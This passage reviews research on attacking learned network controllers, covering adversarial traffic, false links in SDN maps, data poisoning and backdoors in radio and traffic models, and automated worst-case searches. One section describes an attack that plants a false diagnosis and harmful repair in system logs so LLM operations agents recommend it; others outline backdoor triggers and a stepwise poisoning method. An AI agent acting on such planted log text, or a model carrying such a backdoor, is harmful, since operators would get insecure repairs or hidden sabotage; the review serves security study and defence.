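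Retraining on attacked traffic could make the damage last longer. To check this, Miermont and colleagues trained models entirely on attacked traffic and tested them on clean Milan data. The table shows how much higher their average cost was than that of models trained on clean traffic.

| Size of change, as a share of peak traffic | Random direction | Attack with poor estimates | Attack with good estimates | Attack with perfect knowledge |
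|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Random changes did the most lasting harm, while the attack that best misled the current model did almost none. Miermont and colleagues suggest that such an attack leaves a regular pattern in the data, which the new model can learn from without getting worse at ordinary forecasting. An attacker who wants lasting damage would therefore need a different strategy. Every training record came from a period of attack, so an operator who mixes in clean traffic would probably see less damage.

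The attacker would have to send more traffic on a live network than in the replay. To remove traffic equal to 10 per cent of the cell's peak, the attacker must already be sending that much. To add another 10 per cent, the attacker must send up to 20 per cent of the peak in some intervals. The recorded data contained no such baseline traffic from an attacker. The replay also seems to score forecasts against the original traffic, although on a live network the attacker's packets would be part of the demand.

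Miermont and colleagues also gave the attacker favourable estimates of future traffic. They took the true future traffic and added random errors that averaged zero, rather than building a forecasting model for the attacker. They describe the result as an upper bound on the damage for a given level of accuracy. Even so, this is the more useful of the two radio experiments for judging a real threat, because they report how much traffic the attacker has to control and include a random baseline.

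### False links in a controller's map

A controller can also make bad decisions because its map of the network is wrong. In *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues built a tool called Marionette that plants false links in controllers' maps of software-defined networks. They did not test it on a learned controller.

Marionette exploits the fact that discovery packets don't record every switch they pass through. The controller can identify the switch that sent a packet out and the one that returned it, but not any in between. Normally there are none in between, because the next switch returns the packet to the controller. But if a forwarding rule makes that switch pass the packet on, the controller records a direct link between the switches on either side of it. Checking the packet's authenticity doesn't detect this, because the packet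 is genuine.

The controller then plans routes over links that don't exist. Marionette adds more rules to carry traffic where these links are missing, so users stay connected and have no outage to report. It also keeps the number of links on every switch the same, because some defences check for ports with too many links.

All this requires far more access than renting a machine. The attacker needs a malicious control application that can read the map and write forwarding rules, or a malicious controller in a cluster (a group of controllers that share the work). Even a backup controller can be enough. In a test on ONOS, an open-source controller, the attacker impersonated an offline backup that had no direct connection to the switches, and the other controllers installed its rules without checking them.

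An attacker with this access could redirect traffic directly with forwarding rules, but existing tools look for rules that do this. If the attacker gives the legitimate controller a false map instead, the controller computes the diverted routes itself.

Chen and colleagues attacked the five controllers in small emulated networks. They estimated the effect on traffic separately, by calculating shortest paths on larger maps without running a network. In a 36-switch enterprise network, 52 of 120 flows originally passed through a switch where the attacker could eavesdrop. The best false map rerouted up to 32 more through it, while leaving more than 90 per cent of the links unchanged. In a 42-node backbone network, 51 of 89 flows passed a possible monitoring point, and a false map diverted up to 17 of them away from it.

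The evidence that Marionette evades existing defences is weaker than the evidence that it works. Of the monitoring systems that might have caught it, only PicoSDN had public code, and that code lacked the part that builds its record of causes and effects. Chen and colleagues built part of this record by hand from the published algorithm and found that it missed the attack. For the other defences, they argue from each one's design that Marionette would evade it.

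A learned controller might react to a false link quite differently from shortest-path routing, which moves a whole flow as soon as a false shortcut appears. A model that splits traffic among several paths might move only part of the flow, or might overload real links because it was never trained on a map with false links. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Misleading text in logs

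Companies have begun to use language-model agents to investigate faults in their computer systems. An agent reads logs and measurements, looks for the cause, and then recommends or carries out a repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) surveys these agents in network and IT operations. Because the agents' inputs include text, an attacker can try to mislead them with a plausible explanation instead of a carefully chosen number.

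*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack by someone who has no account on the target system, doesn't know how it works inside, and uses only the public website or interface. Earlier researchers had misled reinforcement-learning agents that defend networks, but they assumed the intruder had already broken in.

The attack works because systems often log part of a failed request to help engineers find the fault. The attacker sends many faulty requests that contain a false diagnosis and a harmful repair, and some of this text ends up in the logs. In one example, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text. The burst of errors can also set off an alert, which starts the agent's investigation and leads it to those records.

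Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. They used two agent designs, each with two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get the agent to add an untrusted software source, go back to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times on a freshly installed system.

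The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90 per cent of the 180 runs on average, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make it 89 per cent. A separate language model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's aim, and a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes. Success means only that the agent gave the harmful advice, so where a person has to approve repairs, the attacker still needs that person's approval. The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details about the system.

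The wording of the inserted text mattered a great deal. As a baseline, Pasquini and colleagues used the same route to insert ten ordinary prompt injections, which are texts written to override a model's instructions. None worked on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and in just over half the runs the agent recognised that someone was attacking the system. A false diagnosis looks less suspicious than a new instruction because it fits the task the agent is already doing.

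The success rate was lowest for the hotel-booking service, at 82 per cent. Its records kept only the web addresses of requests, whose encoding garbled the attacker's text. The rate also varied by model, with GPT-4o following the false diagnosis in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 84 per cent. Both models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The applications in the tests had no real fault, which also favoured the attacker. The only signs of trouble were errors that the attacker had caused, so there was no evidence of a real fault to compete with the false diagnosis.

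These were business applications, and the agents didn't choose routes or allocate radio capacity. A network operations agent would face a similar risk if its logs contained text that outsiders can choose, such as the name a device gives when it joins a network. Packet counts and link loads can't contain such text, and this attack wouldn't work on the models described earlier, such as DOTE and Teal, because they take only numbers.

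### Wide-area traffic engineering

A brief search found no published experiment that attacks a learned wide-area traffic-engineering system using only injected traffic. The attack on Blink used real packets, but Blink has no learned model. *Adversarial Network Traffic* (Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili, 2020) reports the nearest result for a neural network. Adding small, specially calculated patterns to network traffic greatly reduced the accuracy of neural networks that classify traffic by type. Some of these networks read packet contents, where an attacker can write almost anything, whereas a traffic-engineering model receives only the total traffic between each pair of sites.

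The radio results don't apply directly to such a model, because the attacker controls so little of its input. Ergu and colleagues could change many of their model's inputs at once. In a network of 100 sites, a traffic matrix has 9,900 entries, and DOTE reads 12 matrices at a time, or 118,800 numbers. Someone who rents machines at two sites can raise only the two entries in each matrix for traffic between those sites. They can lower those entries only by stopping traffic they were already sending.

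The amounts of traffic also differ. A few devices might produce 10 per cent of one cell's peak load. If a cloud provider carries 2 terabits per second between two sites, 10 per cent is 200 gigabits per second, which would take 200 machines sending 1 gigabit per second each. A determined attacker could rent that many, but the bill and the traffic would both be conspicuous.

The attack would also be harder to aim. Miermont and colleagues' attacker could read a cell's total load over the air and use it to choose each change. Outsiders have no comparable way to read a cloud provider's traffic matrix.

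The effect of a wrong decision also differs. Much of the damage in Milan came from the steep rise in cost when the capacity margin ran out, whereas MLU, the usual score in traffic engineering, rises gradually as a traffic split gets worse. A small manipulation of the model would therefore usually do limited harm on a network with plenty of spare capacity. If links are already nearly full, the same manipulation could overload one and cause real losses.

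An experiment would also have to separate regret from the congestion that injected traffic causes by itself. In the earlier example, two links with capacities of 10 and 5 Gb/s carry 12 Gb/s between them. An attacker who adds 1.2 Gb/s raises the best possible MLU from 0.8 to 0.88. If the extra traffic also led a learned controller to switch to an even split, the smaller link would carry 6.6 Gb/s and the MLU would be 1.32. The regret would be 1.32 minus 0.88, or 0.44.

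Traffic engineering might be more exposed than capacity forecasting in one respect, because DOTE's input covers 12 traffic matrices while the forecaster's covers six measurements. If DOTE ran every five minutes, a single burst of injected traffic would stay in its input for an hour and could affect 12 decisions in a row. The size of the effect would depend on how heavily the trained model relies on older matrices.

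## Experiments that corrupt the training data

Injected traffic that gets into a controller's training data can influence every decision the next version makes, even after that traffic has dropped out of the controller's input.

An operator who retrains a controller on logged traffic also trains it on any traffic an attacker sent. An operator who pools measurements from many base stations or clients trusts that none of them sends false measurements, and one who buys a dataset or a trained model trusts the supplier.

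Some attackers want to make the model worse overall, which the operator may notice when testing the new version. Others want to plant a backdoor, which ordinary tests are likely to miss because they don't contain the trigger. To use it, the attacker needs a way to deliver the trigger later.

### A backdoor in a radio controller

*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) presents MalO-RAN, a framework for planting backdoors in xApps and measuring their effects. The target model divides a base station's 50 resource blocks among three slices, or classes of service: broadband, machine-to-machine and low-latency traffic. It chooses from 21 allocations, and its reward is the ratio of blocks granted to blocks requested.

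The training data came from Colosseum, the emulator used in the earlier O-RAN experiment. The data covers 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations and 42 users, or about 35.5 million observations after cleaning.

To plant the backdoor, a program overwrites some measurements with trigger values in a small share of the observations during training. It also changes the reward so that the attacker's chosen action appears successful. In this experiment, that action gives the broadband slice 3 blocks, the smallest allocation in the dataset.

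Lacava and colleagues tried two triggers. The first sets the number of users to 19 and the power headroom (a phone's report of its spare transmission power) to 15. Both values look plausible, but neither occurs in the dataset. The second uses impossible values, such as a throughput of −2.

They also compared two existing attack methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount. SleeperNets waits until a training episode ends, then uses the outcome to calculate how much to change the reward. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's action when it received the trigger.

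| Share of observations altered | SleeperNets, plausible trigger | SleeperNets, impossible trigger | TrojDRL, either trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3% | 3% | under 1% |
| 1% | 90% | 91% | under 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% | under 1% |
| 25% | 1% | 2% | under 1% |

The reported success rate of up to 0.9 therefore applies to one method at two of the four poisoning levels. In every other case, the model chose the attacker's action less than 4.8 per cent of the time, the rate expected from random choice.

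It isn't clear why SleeperNets failed at 25 per cent. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to ignore measurements that no longer matched the rewards. They also suggest that it may have ended up always choosing the attacker's action, but that should have produced a success rate near 100 per cent.

The other headline figure, an average drop in throughput of 87 per cent, comes from a separate test. Lacava and colleagues installed a poisoned xApp on a live network inside Colosseum, where one base station was sending data to one phone. When the trigger began, the broadband allocation fell from about 30 blocks to 3, and the phone's throughput fell with it. Sometimes the trigger failed and the allocation briefly recovered.

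The 87 per cent loss of throughput is for one user, not the whole network. It is that large mostly because the attacker chose to cut the phone from 30 blocks to 3, which removes 90 per cent of its capacity.

The attacker in these tests trains the model, as an outside supplier might, and can change any observation or reward during training. MalO-RAN also includes a weaker attacker who can only alter data, but Lacava and colleagues didn't test this one. They consider it unlikely in O-RAN, which requires models to be trained offline before deployment. The experiment therefore provides evidence about dishonest suppliers, but little evidence about outsiders who slip bad records into an honest operator's dataset.

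A dishonest supplier could also write the harmful rule into the xApp's ordinary code, but if the rule is hidden in the model's weights, nobody can find it by reading the code.

Lacava and colleagues assume that the attacker delivers the trigger by altering measurements on their way to the xApp, or by using another xApp to change them in a shared database. An attacker with enough phones might be able to produce the plausible trigger without tampering, since phones count as users and report their own power headroom, but the researchers didn't test this.

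### Training on data from many base stations

Pooled training gives each of many participants a little influence over the model. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) is an early study of this problem. Zheng and Li trained neural networks to forecast traffic in 100 mobile cells, using records from Milan or Trentino in Italy, and made 20 of the cells malicious. Each malicious cell had access only to its own data and didn't cooperate with the others.

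In one set of tests, every cell sent its records to a central server. Each malicious cell could change its own values by up to 20 per cent of the gap between its highest and lowest traffic. The mean squared error of the forecasts rose by 28 to 240 per cent, depending on the model and dataset.

Filtering the records had mixed results. A standard filter, which removes records far from the average, increased the error in five of six datasets because it removed many genuine records. Zheng and Li's own filter removes records in which traffic jumps most from one measurement to the next. It brought the error close to normal in several datasets but increased it for calls in Trentino. They did not test the filter against an attacker who knew about it and made smoother changes.

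In their other tests, Zheng and Li used federated training. Each cell trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a shared model. A malicious cell can send any changes, and in these tests it multiplied harmful ones by 1,000 or more. When the server simply averaged the changes, the error rose by a factor of more than 100 million.

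Servers can combine the changes more robustly, such as by taking the median for each weight. These methods failed on their own because the server used only 10 randomly chosen cells in each round. At least half of the 10 are malicious in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. One such round could be enough to ruin the model, and the chance of at least one in 100 rounds is 92 per cent.

Zheng and Li then added a check that rejects unusually large changes. Combined with a robust method called Multi-Krum, the check limited the increase in error to between 5 and 16 per cent in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, which covers text messages in Trentino, the error still rose by 91 per cent.

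In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue that taking over real base stations is unrealistic, so their attacker adds fake ones to the training instead. They call this "fake traffic injection", although the fake stations send only model updates and no packets.

With median aggregation, the average error rose from 0.211 to 0.229 with 5 per cent fake stations and to 0.258 with 10 per cent. With 20 per cent, it passed 100, the highest value reported. The paper's own defence, which discards extreme values before averaging, brought the error down to 72, still more than 300 times the normal level. The attack depends on the server accepting unknown base stations, and an operator can keep a list of its own stations so that the server rejects any others.

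Forecasts don't control anything by themselves, so these errors don't show how much service users would lose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, attacked a controller that puts small base stations to sleep to save energy. Twenty stations train the controller together. In a simulation with three malicious stations, corrupting the training records did much less harm than corrupting the model updates directly.

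| Attack by 3 of 20 stations | Fall in throughput | Fall in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the reward in about 5% of records | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Send fake weights that resemble honest ones | 36.5% | 28.7% |
| Train the model to do badly while keeping its weights close to the shared model | 69.3% | 79.5% |

A corrupted record affects the model only when the training program happens to select it, and training on the uncorrupted records counteracts that effect. By contrast, a false change to the weights alters the shared model directly.

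The best defence let each station keep its own model and learn from the shared one only while the two made similar decisions. It restored performance to about 95 per cent of normal. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also give a proof of a limit on how many wrong decisions any attack could cause. However, the proof and the stations' check compare the two models in opposite directions, and the measure they use gives different results in each direction. The limit therefore doesn't strictly apply to the defence they tested.

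### An attacker who only sends traffic

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker with far less access, who can add connections to a network but can't remove traffic, edit stored records or change their labels. The targets are classifiers, models that sort traffic into types such as harmless and malicious. Their inputs are 30-second summaries of each computer's connections, including counts of connections, packets and bytes.

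The attack works as follows:

1. Estimate which features of the summary matter most to the classifier.
2. Choose values for them that are high but still realistic for malicious traffic.
3. Find a real sequence of connections that produces roughly those values.
4. Make the same connections from computers whose traffic the defender will label harmless.

The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless traffic. Later, the attacker adds the same connections to malicious activity, and the classifier lets it through.

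In tests on botnet traffic, altering 0.1 per cent of the training records gave the attack a success rate of up to 70 per cent against a classifier built from decision trees. With 1 per cent altered, the rate reached 95 per cent. The success rate is measured among malicious examples that a clean model caught, and is the share that the poisoned model labelled harmless once they carried the trigger. A neural network was generally harder to fool.

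The poisoning barely affected accuracy on ordinary traffic, and a standard anomaly detector missed almost all the poisoned records unless it was allowed to raise many false alarms. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (2024) reports a similar contrast in another network dataset, where changing the labels on 1 per cent of the data cut accuracy to about 4 per cent, which is easy to notice, while subtly changing the features left it at 96 per cent.

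The attack was much weaker when a second neural network first compressed the records. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data then gave a success rate of 7 per cent, and poisoning 10 per cent gave 63 per cent. The attacker also needed a much more visible trigger, which took up 50 of the 100 connections in each record.

Severi and colleagues show that an attacker can design a backdoor around features that real traffic can produce, without access to the training system. This should also apply to controllers. The low poisoning rates may not apply, because each of the classifier's records describes a single computer, which the attacker may fully control, while each number in a traffic matrix combines the traffic of everyone who sends data between two sites.

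### From injected traffic to a retrained controller

The studies assume very different kinds of access.

| Study | What the attacker controls during training | What the attacker knows | Access needed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacava and colleagues | The whole training process | Everything about the model | A way to alter the xApp's measurements |
| Zheng and Li, pooled records | Stored records from 20 of 100 cells | Those cells' own records | None |
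| Zheng and Li, federated | Model changes from 20 of 100 cells | Those cells' own records and the shared model | None |
| Zhang, Fang and colleagues | Model changes from fake base stations | The shared model | None |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | The sleep controller at 3 of 20 stations | The shared model and, for the strongest attack, those stations' records | None |
| Severi and colleagues | Some traffic that the defender will label harmless | A sample of similar labelled traffic | The ability to send the trigger connections |

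Only the last of these attackers has to rely on traffic alone, and none of the studies tests such an attack on a traffic-engineering controller. The attack is possible only if the operator trains on live traffic. Sage and Pensieve, as their developers built them, learned from emulated or simulated networks, so an outsider's packets never reached their training data.

For a system like DOTE, affecting enough training records looks easy. If an operator trains it on 10,000 traffic matrices, recorded every five minutes for about five weeks, an attacker could affect 1 per cent of them by sending traffic for a little over eight hours in total. Ten separate five-minute bursts might even be enough, because each matrix is part of the input to 12 training examples, so the bursts would affect about 120 examples.

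Sampling wouldn't hide the attacker's traffic either. A machine that sends 1 gigabit per second in full-size packets sends about 25 million packets in five minutes. Switches that record one packet in 1,000 would still record about 25,000 of them, enough to estimate the volume to within about 1 per cent.

A bigger obstacle for the attacker is that everyone's traffic is added together. An extra gigabit per second adds only 0.05 per cent to the traffic between two sites that normally exchange 2 terabits per second, so it disappears among ordinary changes. It adds 20 per cent if the sites normally exchange 5 gigabits per second, so an attacker would do better to put a trigger on a quiet pair of sites.

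The operator could filter out sudden jumps, as Zheng and Li did. But a filter strict enough to remove the attacker's bursts could also remove many genuine surges in customer demand, which the controller has to learn to handle.

The hardest step is teaching the model a harmful response. DOTE's training data has no labels, and unlike in MalO-RAN, the attacker can't change the reward. The model learns which splits would have worked best for the traffic that came next, so an attacker would have to send a recognisable pattern between two quiet sites, follow it with heavy traffic on a busy route, and repeat this until the model associated the two. Sending the pattern alone could then make the controller reserve room for traffic that never arrives.

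The pattern might take little effort to produce, but the heavy traffic would have to be large enough to change which split is best. The attacker would also have to keep this up until the operator next retrains, without knowing when that will be, and it could be weeks away. Repeating an attack that misleads the current model may achieve nothing, since such attacks did almost no lasting harm after retraining in the capacity-forecasting experiment.

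If the attacker succeeded, the operator would have trouble noticing. The new model would have learned a real pattern in the recorded traffic, so it would score better on that traffic than a model that had not learned it.

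## Automated searches for the conditions a controller handles worst

Every attack described so far started with a person's idea of how to mislead a controller, but a program can also search for weaknesses without such an idea. It runs the controller under a set of network conditions, scores the result, changes the conditions and tries again, often hundreds or thousands of times.

Whether the search is useful depends on how it scores network conditions. If the score rewards only low performance, the search ends at a dead link or a path that loses every packet. No controller can do well there, so the tester learns nothing about the one under test.

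### Scoring the avoidable loss

A better score compares the controller's performance with the best possible under the same conditions. *Robustifying Network Protocols with Adversarial Examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) started this line of work. According to *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), the 2019 paper used reinforcement learning to find conditions in which video players and congestion controllers performed far worse than a model of the optimum.

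*AdvNet* scores conditions by the gap between a target and a reference, so *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* is wrong to list it among searches that only minimise a controller's reward. It is probably wrong to list the 2019 paper there too, since all five researchers who wrote that paper also worked on *AdvNet*.

The avoidable loss is the controller's regret. Let $e$ be a scenario, meaning a sequence of network conditions such as a link's bandwidth in each interval. Let $J(\pi; e)$ be the total reward that controller $\pi$ can expect in that scenario, and let $\pi^*_e$ be the controller that does best in it. Then

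$$R(e) = J(\pi^*_e; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

In an invented example with rewards out of 100, the best controller scores 3 during an outage and the tested one scores 2, so the regret is 1. On a fast link that occasionally loses a packet, the best controller scores 90 and the tested one 40, so the regret is 50. A search for low reward would pick the outage, while a search for high regret would pick the fast link.

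Sage has a weakness of the second kind. On a fast link with intermittent loss, it delivered 94 per cent less throughput than BBR, a hand-designed congestion controller that estimates the link's bandwidth and doesn't treat each lost packet as a sign of congestion.

### ReGuard's two-level search

ReGuard, presented in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searches for scenarios with high regret, meaning those where the controller does much worse than another controller could have done. At the outer level of the search, a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next network conditions within limits that the operator sets. The inner level works out how well another controller could have done under those conditions.

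Nobody can compute the best possible controller for every scenario, so ReGuard uses stand-ins:

- For Sage, it runs BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older loss-based algorithm, and takes whichever scores best.
- For Park, a learned load balancer that assigns jobs to ten servers, it takes the best of three simple rules. One of them, Least Completion Time, picks the server that would finish the job soonest.
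- For Pensieve, it tries every sequence of bitrates for the next few chunks, with the bandwidth already known.

Comparing Sage with other controllers needs a special setup, because each controller's packets change the queue that it then measures. ReGuard gives each controller its own emulated link and changes all the links at the same moment, so every controller has the same bandwidth and its queue holds only its own packets.

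The developers prove a lower bound on the regret of the scenario $\tilde e$ that the search returns:

$$R(\tilde e) \ge \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta(e^*)$$

Here $e^*$ is the true worst scenario. The error term $\varepsilon$ is the most by which the returned scenario's gap can fall short of the largest gap available with the stand-ins, and $\delta(e^*)$ is the most by which the best stand-in can fall short of the true optimum in $e^*$. The proof works because a weaker reference can only make the measured gap smaller, and by no more than $\delta$.

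Apart from measurement noise, a gap of 60 per cent against a stand-in proves that the worst case is at least that bad. An operator would need values for both of the guarantee's error terms to rule out a much worse case, and the paper gives neither. The paper also acknowledges that reinforcement learning may not find a near-optimal scenario.

$\delta$ is also ambiguous because its formal definition takes the optimum over a chosen set of reference controllers. If that set contains only BBR, Cubic and NewReno, $\delta$ is zero for Sage, and the guarantee is only about those three. If it contains every conceivable controller, $\delta$ could be large, and its size is unknown.

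### What it found in Sage, Park and Pensieve

The table shows the average gaps the searches found. The last two columns come from new searches against the same controllers after ReGuard added protective rules.

| Controller and measure | Normal traces | Strongest other search | ReGuard | After one round of rules | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sage, relative performance | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
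| Park, completion time | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Pensieve, base-10 logarithm of lost quality | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 1.93 | 1.24 |

Once the logarithm is undone, the gaps ReGuard found were 1.6 times as large as those found by the strongest other search when tested on Sage, 6.2 times as large on Park and 7.0 times as large on Pensieve. The Park figures aren't fully consistent, because the experiment with repeated rounds starts from a gap of 33.5 per cent instead of 43.5 per cent.

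Among the other searches, random sampling was the strongest for both Sage and Pensieve. Sage therefore lost about 41 per cent in an average random scenario, so conditions it handles badly are common within the range the developers allowed. How common they are on real networks depends on how closely that range matches real conditions.

Park's failure is the most convincing of the three. In ReGuard's scenarios, Park sent 76 per cent of jobs to one slow server, compared with 6 per cent on normal workloads. At least one fast server was idle at 98 per cent of these decisions. The mistake was avoidable, since Least Completion Time, a one-line rule, outperformed Park and sent 81 per cent of the same jobs to the fast servers.

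Pensieve's figure is harder to interpret. A logarithm of 4.84 means a loss of about 69,000 quality points. Each second of stalled video lowers the score by 4.3 points, so the loss equals about four and a half hours of extra stalling, which suggests the link was carrying almost no data.

In the most extreme case reported, Pensieve picked the highest bitrate on a link carrying 1 kilobit per second. A four-second chunk at that quality would take nearly five hours to download. The reference picked the lowest bitrate, at which the chunk would still take 20 minutes. Pensieve's choice was far worse, but any viewer would have left in either case. A search for high regret can therefore return to near-outages if the penalty for a mistake has no upper limit, because the penalties are largest there. The reference also knew the future bandwidth, which no real player does.

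The comparison between Sage and BBR also needs care, because a larger congestion window is not always better. In the drop to 5 megabits per second described earlier, BBR regained half its congestion window within 50 milliseconds, while Sage took more than nine seconds. Over the first second, BBR's window averaged 1,097 packets and Sage's averaged 19. But a link of 5 megabits per second carries only about 417 full-size packets a second. A window of 19 packets would keep it full if the round trip were 45 milliseconds or less, and the link would take 2.6 seconds to send 1,097 packets.

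While capacity is low, much of the difference in window size may come from BBR overfilling the queue. Sage's slowness does more harm once capacity returns. After the longest low-capacity period, BBR's window passed 1,000 packets in under a second, while Sage's took 1.85 seconds to pass 100.

### Turning failures into rules

ReGuard also uses the stand-ins to correct the controller. For each bad scenario, it compares the controller's decisions with those of the best-performing reference and labels each state "back off", "push harder" or "leave alone". A second program learns simple threshold rules that reproduce these labels. One rule for Pensieve keeps the bitrate below 750 kilobits per second when the buffer is nearly empty, recent throughput is in its lowest tenth, recent delay is in its highest twentieth and the next chunk is large.

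On held-out scenarios from ReGuard's own search, the first round of rules removed 85 per cent of the gap for Pensieve, 80 per cent for Sage and 79 per cent for Park. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal traces. Retraining on difficult scenarios worsened performance on normal traces, and in the worst case made Sage's small gap there about 15 times larger.

The rules worked less well in some other scenarios. In those found by Indago, an earlier search tool, they removed only 22 per cent of Pensieve's gap and 36 per cent of Park's. An operator who tests a protection only on scenarios like those that produced it would therefore overestimate how well it works.

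The repeated searches are a better test because an attacker who knows about the rules would look for scenarios that get around them. By the third round, the gaps had fallen close to normal levels. However, these searches changed actual network conditions and did not test falsified telemetry, which could mislead both the rules and the controller because they use the same measurements.

### Searches on traffic engineering

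In traffic engineering, the reference can be a true optimum, because a conventional solver can compute the best split for a given traffic matrix. The search method depends on how much the tester knows about the controller.

White-box tools need a complete mathematical description of the system they test, which is impractical for a large neural network. Black-box tools only run the system and look at its output. In 2024, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, in *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, proposed a method that uses some of the system's internals but doesn't require a precise model of every component.

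Partial access helps with a controller like DOTE because the kind of calculation that adjusts its weights in training can also measure how each traffic demand affects the MLU. A search can use the result to choose which demands to raise or lower next.

Namyar and colleagues report that a state-of-the-art learned traffic-engineering system can perform six times worse than the optimum, much worse than its developers had found. If they measured maximum link utilization (MLU), then where optimal routing would load the busiest link to 40 per cent of its capacity, the system would assign some link 2.4 times the traffic it can carry.

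Many newer systems don't offer even partial access, because they call a language model that runs on another company's computers. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, built a black-box search called LENS for these. It works in stages:

1. Start from a valid traffic matrix and edit several demands.
2. Run both the controller and an exact solver on the edited matrix, and use the difference in delivered traffic as the reward for reinforcement learning.
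3. After a first pass, replace each demand with other values to see which ones the gap depends on.
4. Freeze those demands and continue the search on the rest.

LENS was tested on LMTE, the language-model system for wide-area networks, using B4, the network that links Google's datacentres. LMTE had first been trained to more than 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out traffic. With no limits on traffic, LENS found a traffic matrix for which the gap between the optimum and what LMTE delivered was 57.5 per cent of the network's total link capacity. No routing can deliver more than that total capacity, so LMTE delivered at least 57.5 per cent less than the optimum.

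They then capped each demand and the total traffic at their largest values in the training data, and LMTE's gap shrank to about 15 per cent. For Teal, which they trained on the same data to the same accuracy, the gap was 64.7 per cent without the caps and 9.4 per cent with them. Teal therefore looks worse than LMTE in the search without caps and better in the search with them.

The limited figures are more relevant to an operator, but they can still reflect combinations of demands that may never occur together. They are also the largest gaps from five runs, whereas the figures in ReGuard's table are averages.

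A search can miss the worst case without any sign that it has, so the most useful check on LENS is its result on demand pinning, a hand-written method that sends small demands along the shortest path and optimises only the large ones. MetaOpt, a white-box tool, can prove the worst case for this method, and LENS reached the same gap without a description of the method. LMTE and Teal have no proven worst case to compare with.

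### Are learned controllers weaker than those they replace?

ReGuard ran its search against Sage but not against BBR, Cubic or NewReno, so the large gaps it found don't show that learned controllers are unusually fragile. In each scenario, it compared Sage with whichever of the three did best. A controller can lose to the best of several others in many scenarios and still be better than each of them overall.

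Ahmed and colleagues tested 17 hand-designed congestion controllers from the Linux kernel, using each as the target and every other one as the reference. Their search set bandwidth between 1 and 100 megabits per second and delay between 5 and 100 milliseconds, and changed both every 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the conditions with the largest gaps between target and reference, combines them and makes random changes.

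Because the tests ran real kernel code, the same conditions gave different scores on different runs, and the highest score was partly due to luck. The researchers therefore used the last tenth of each two-hour search to rerun the 25 best candidates, repeatedly dropping the lower-scoring half until only a few remained.

The search succeeded in 448 of 544 tests and found at least one serious weakness in every controller. When throughput was the only measure, BBR always delivered less than a fifth of the reference's throughput, and Vegas, which slows down when delay rises, delivered less than a tenth. Controllers without neural networks can therefore also have large avoidable losses.

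BBR's failure came from a bug in the Linux kernel. The search kept the delay high for about a second and then cut it, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender resent a packet that was only late, the receiver mishandled the duplicate, and the connection stalled until a timer expired. The bug didn't reappear in a newer kernel, but the search still found conditions in which two versions of BBR did much worse than Cubic.

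*CCLab* compares learned and hand-designed controllers. In its first test, a program altered one measurement, the minimum round-trip time, before the controller received it. Sending less normally shortens queues, so the program was designed to reduce the controller's bandwidth use without that benefit.

When the program could alter the measurement by up to 5 per cent, only BBR's bandwidth use fell much. With changes of up to 50 per cent, bandwidth use fell by 15 percentage points for BBR, 11 for Vegas, 8 for Orca and 3 for Canopy.

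This test favours controllers with many inputs. BBR sets its sending rate from two main estimates, including the minimum round-trip time, while a learned controller can rely on its other inputs if one is wrong. The result is evidence that Orca and Canopy tolerate one bad measurement, but an attacker who can falsify one may well be able to falsify several.

In the second test, mentioned earlier, the program changed the link's bandwidth and left the measurements alone. It produced one difficult trace for each of six controllers, and *CCLab* then ran every controller on all six traces. The table shows the share of available bandwidth that each controller used.

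| Controller | Random traces | Trace made for it | Worst of the six traces | Total fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 19 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 17 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18 |
| LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 30 |

The main comparison uses each controller's worst result across the six traces. On the traces made for them, Cubic lost 8 points and LP 10, about the same as Canopy's 7 and Orca's 10. The much larger losses for Cubic and LP came from traces made for other controllers. So when the search targeted Cubic, it found less than half of the largest loss Cubic had on the six traces. The search may have missed as much for Orca and Canopy, and six traces are too few to rule that out.

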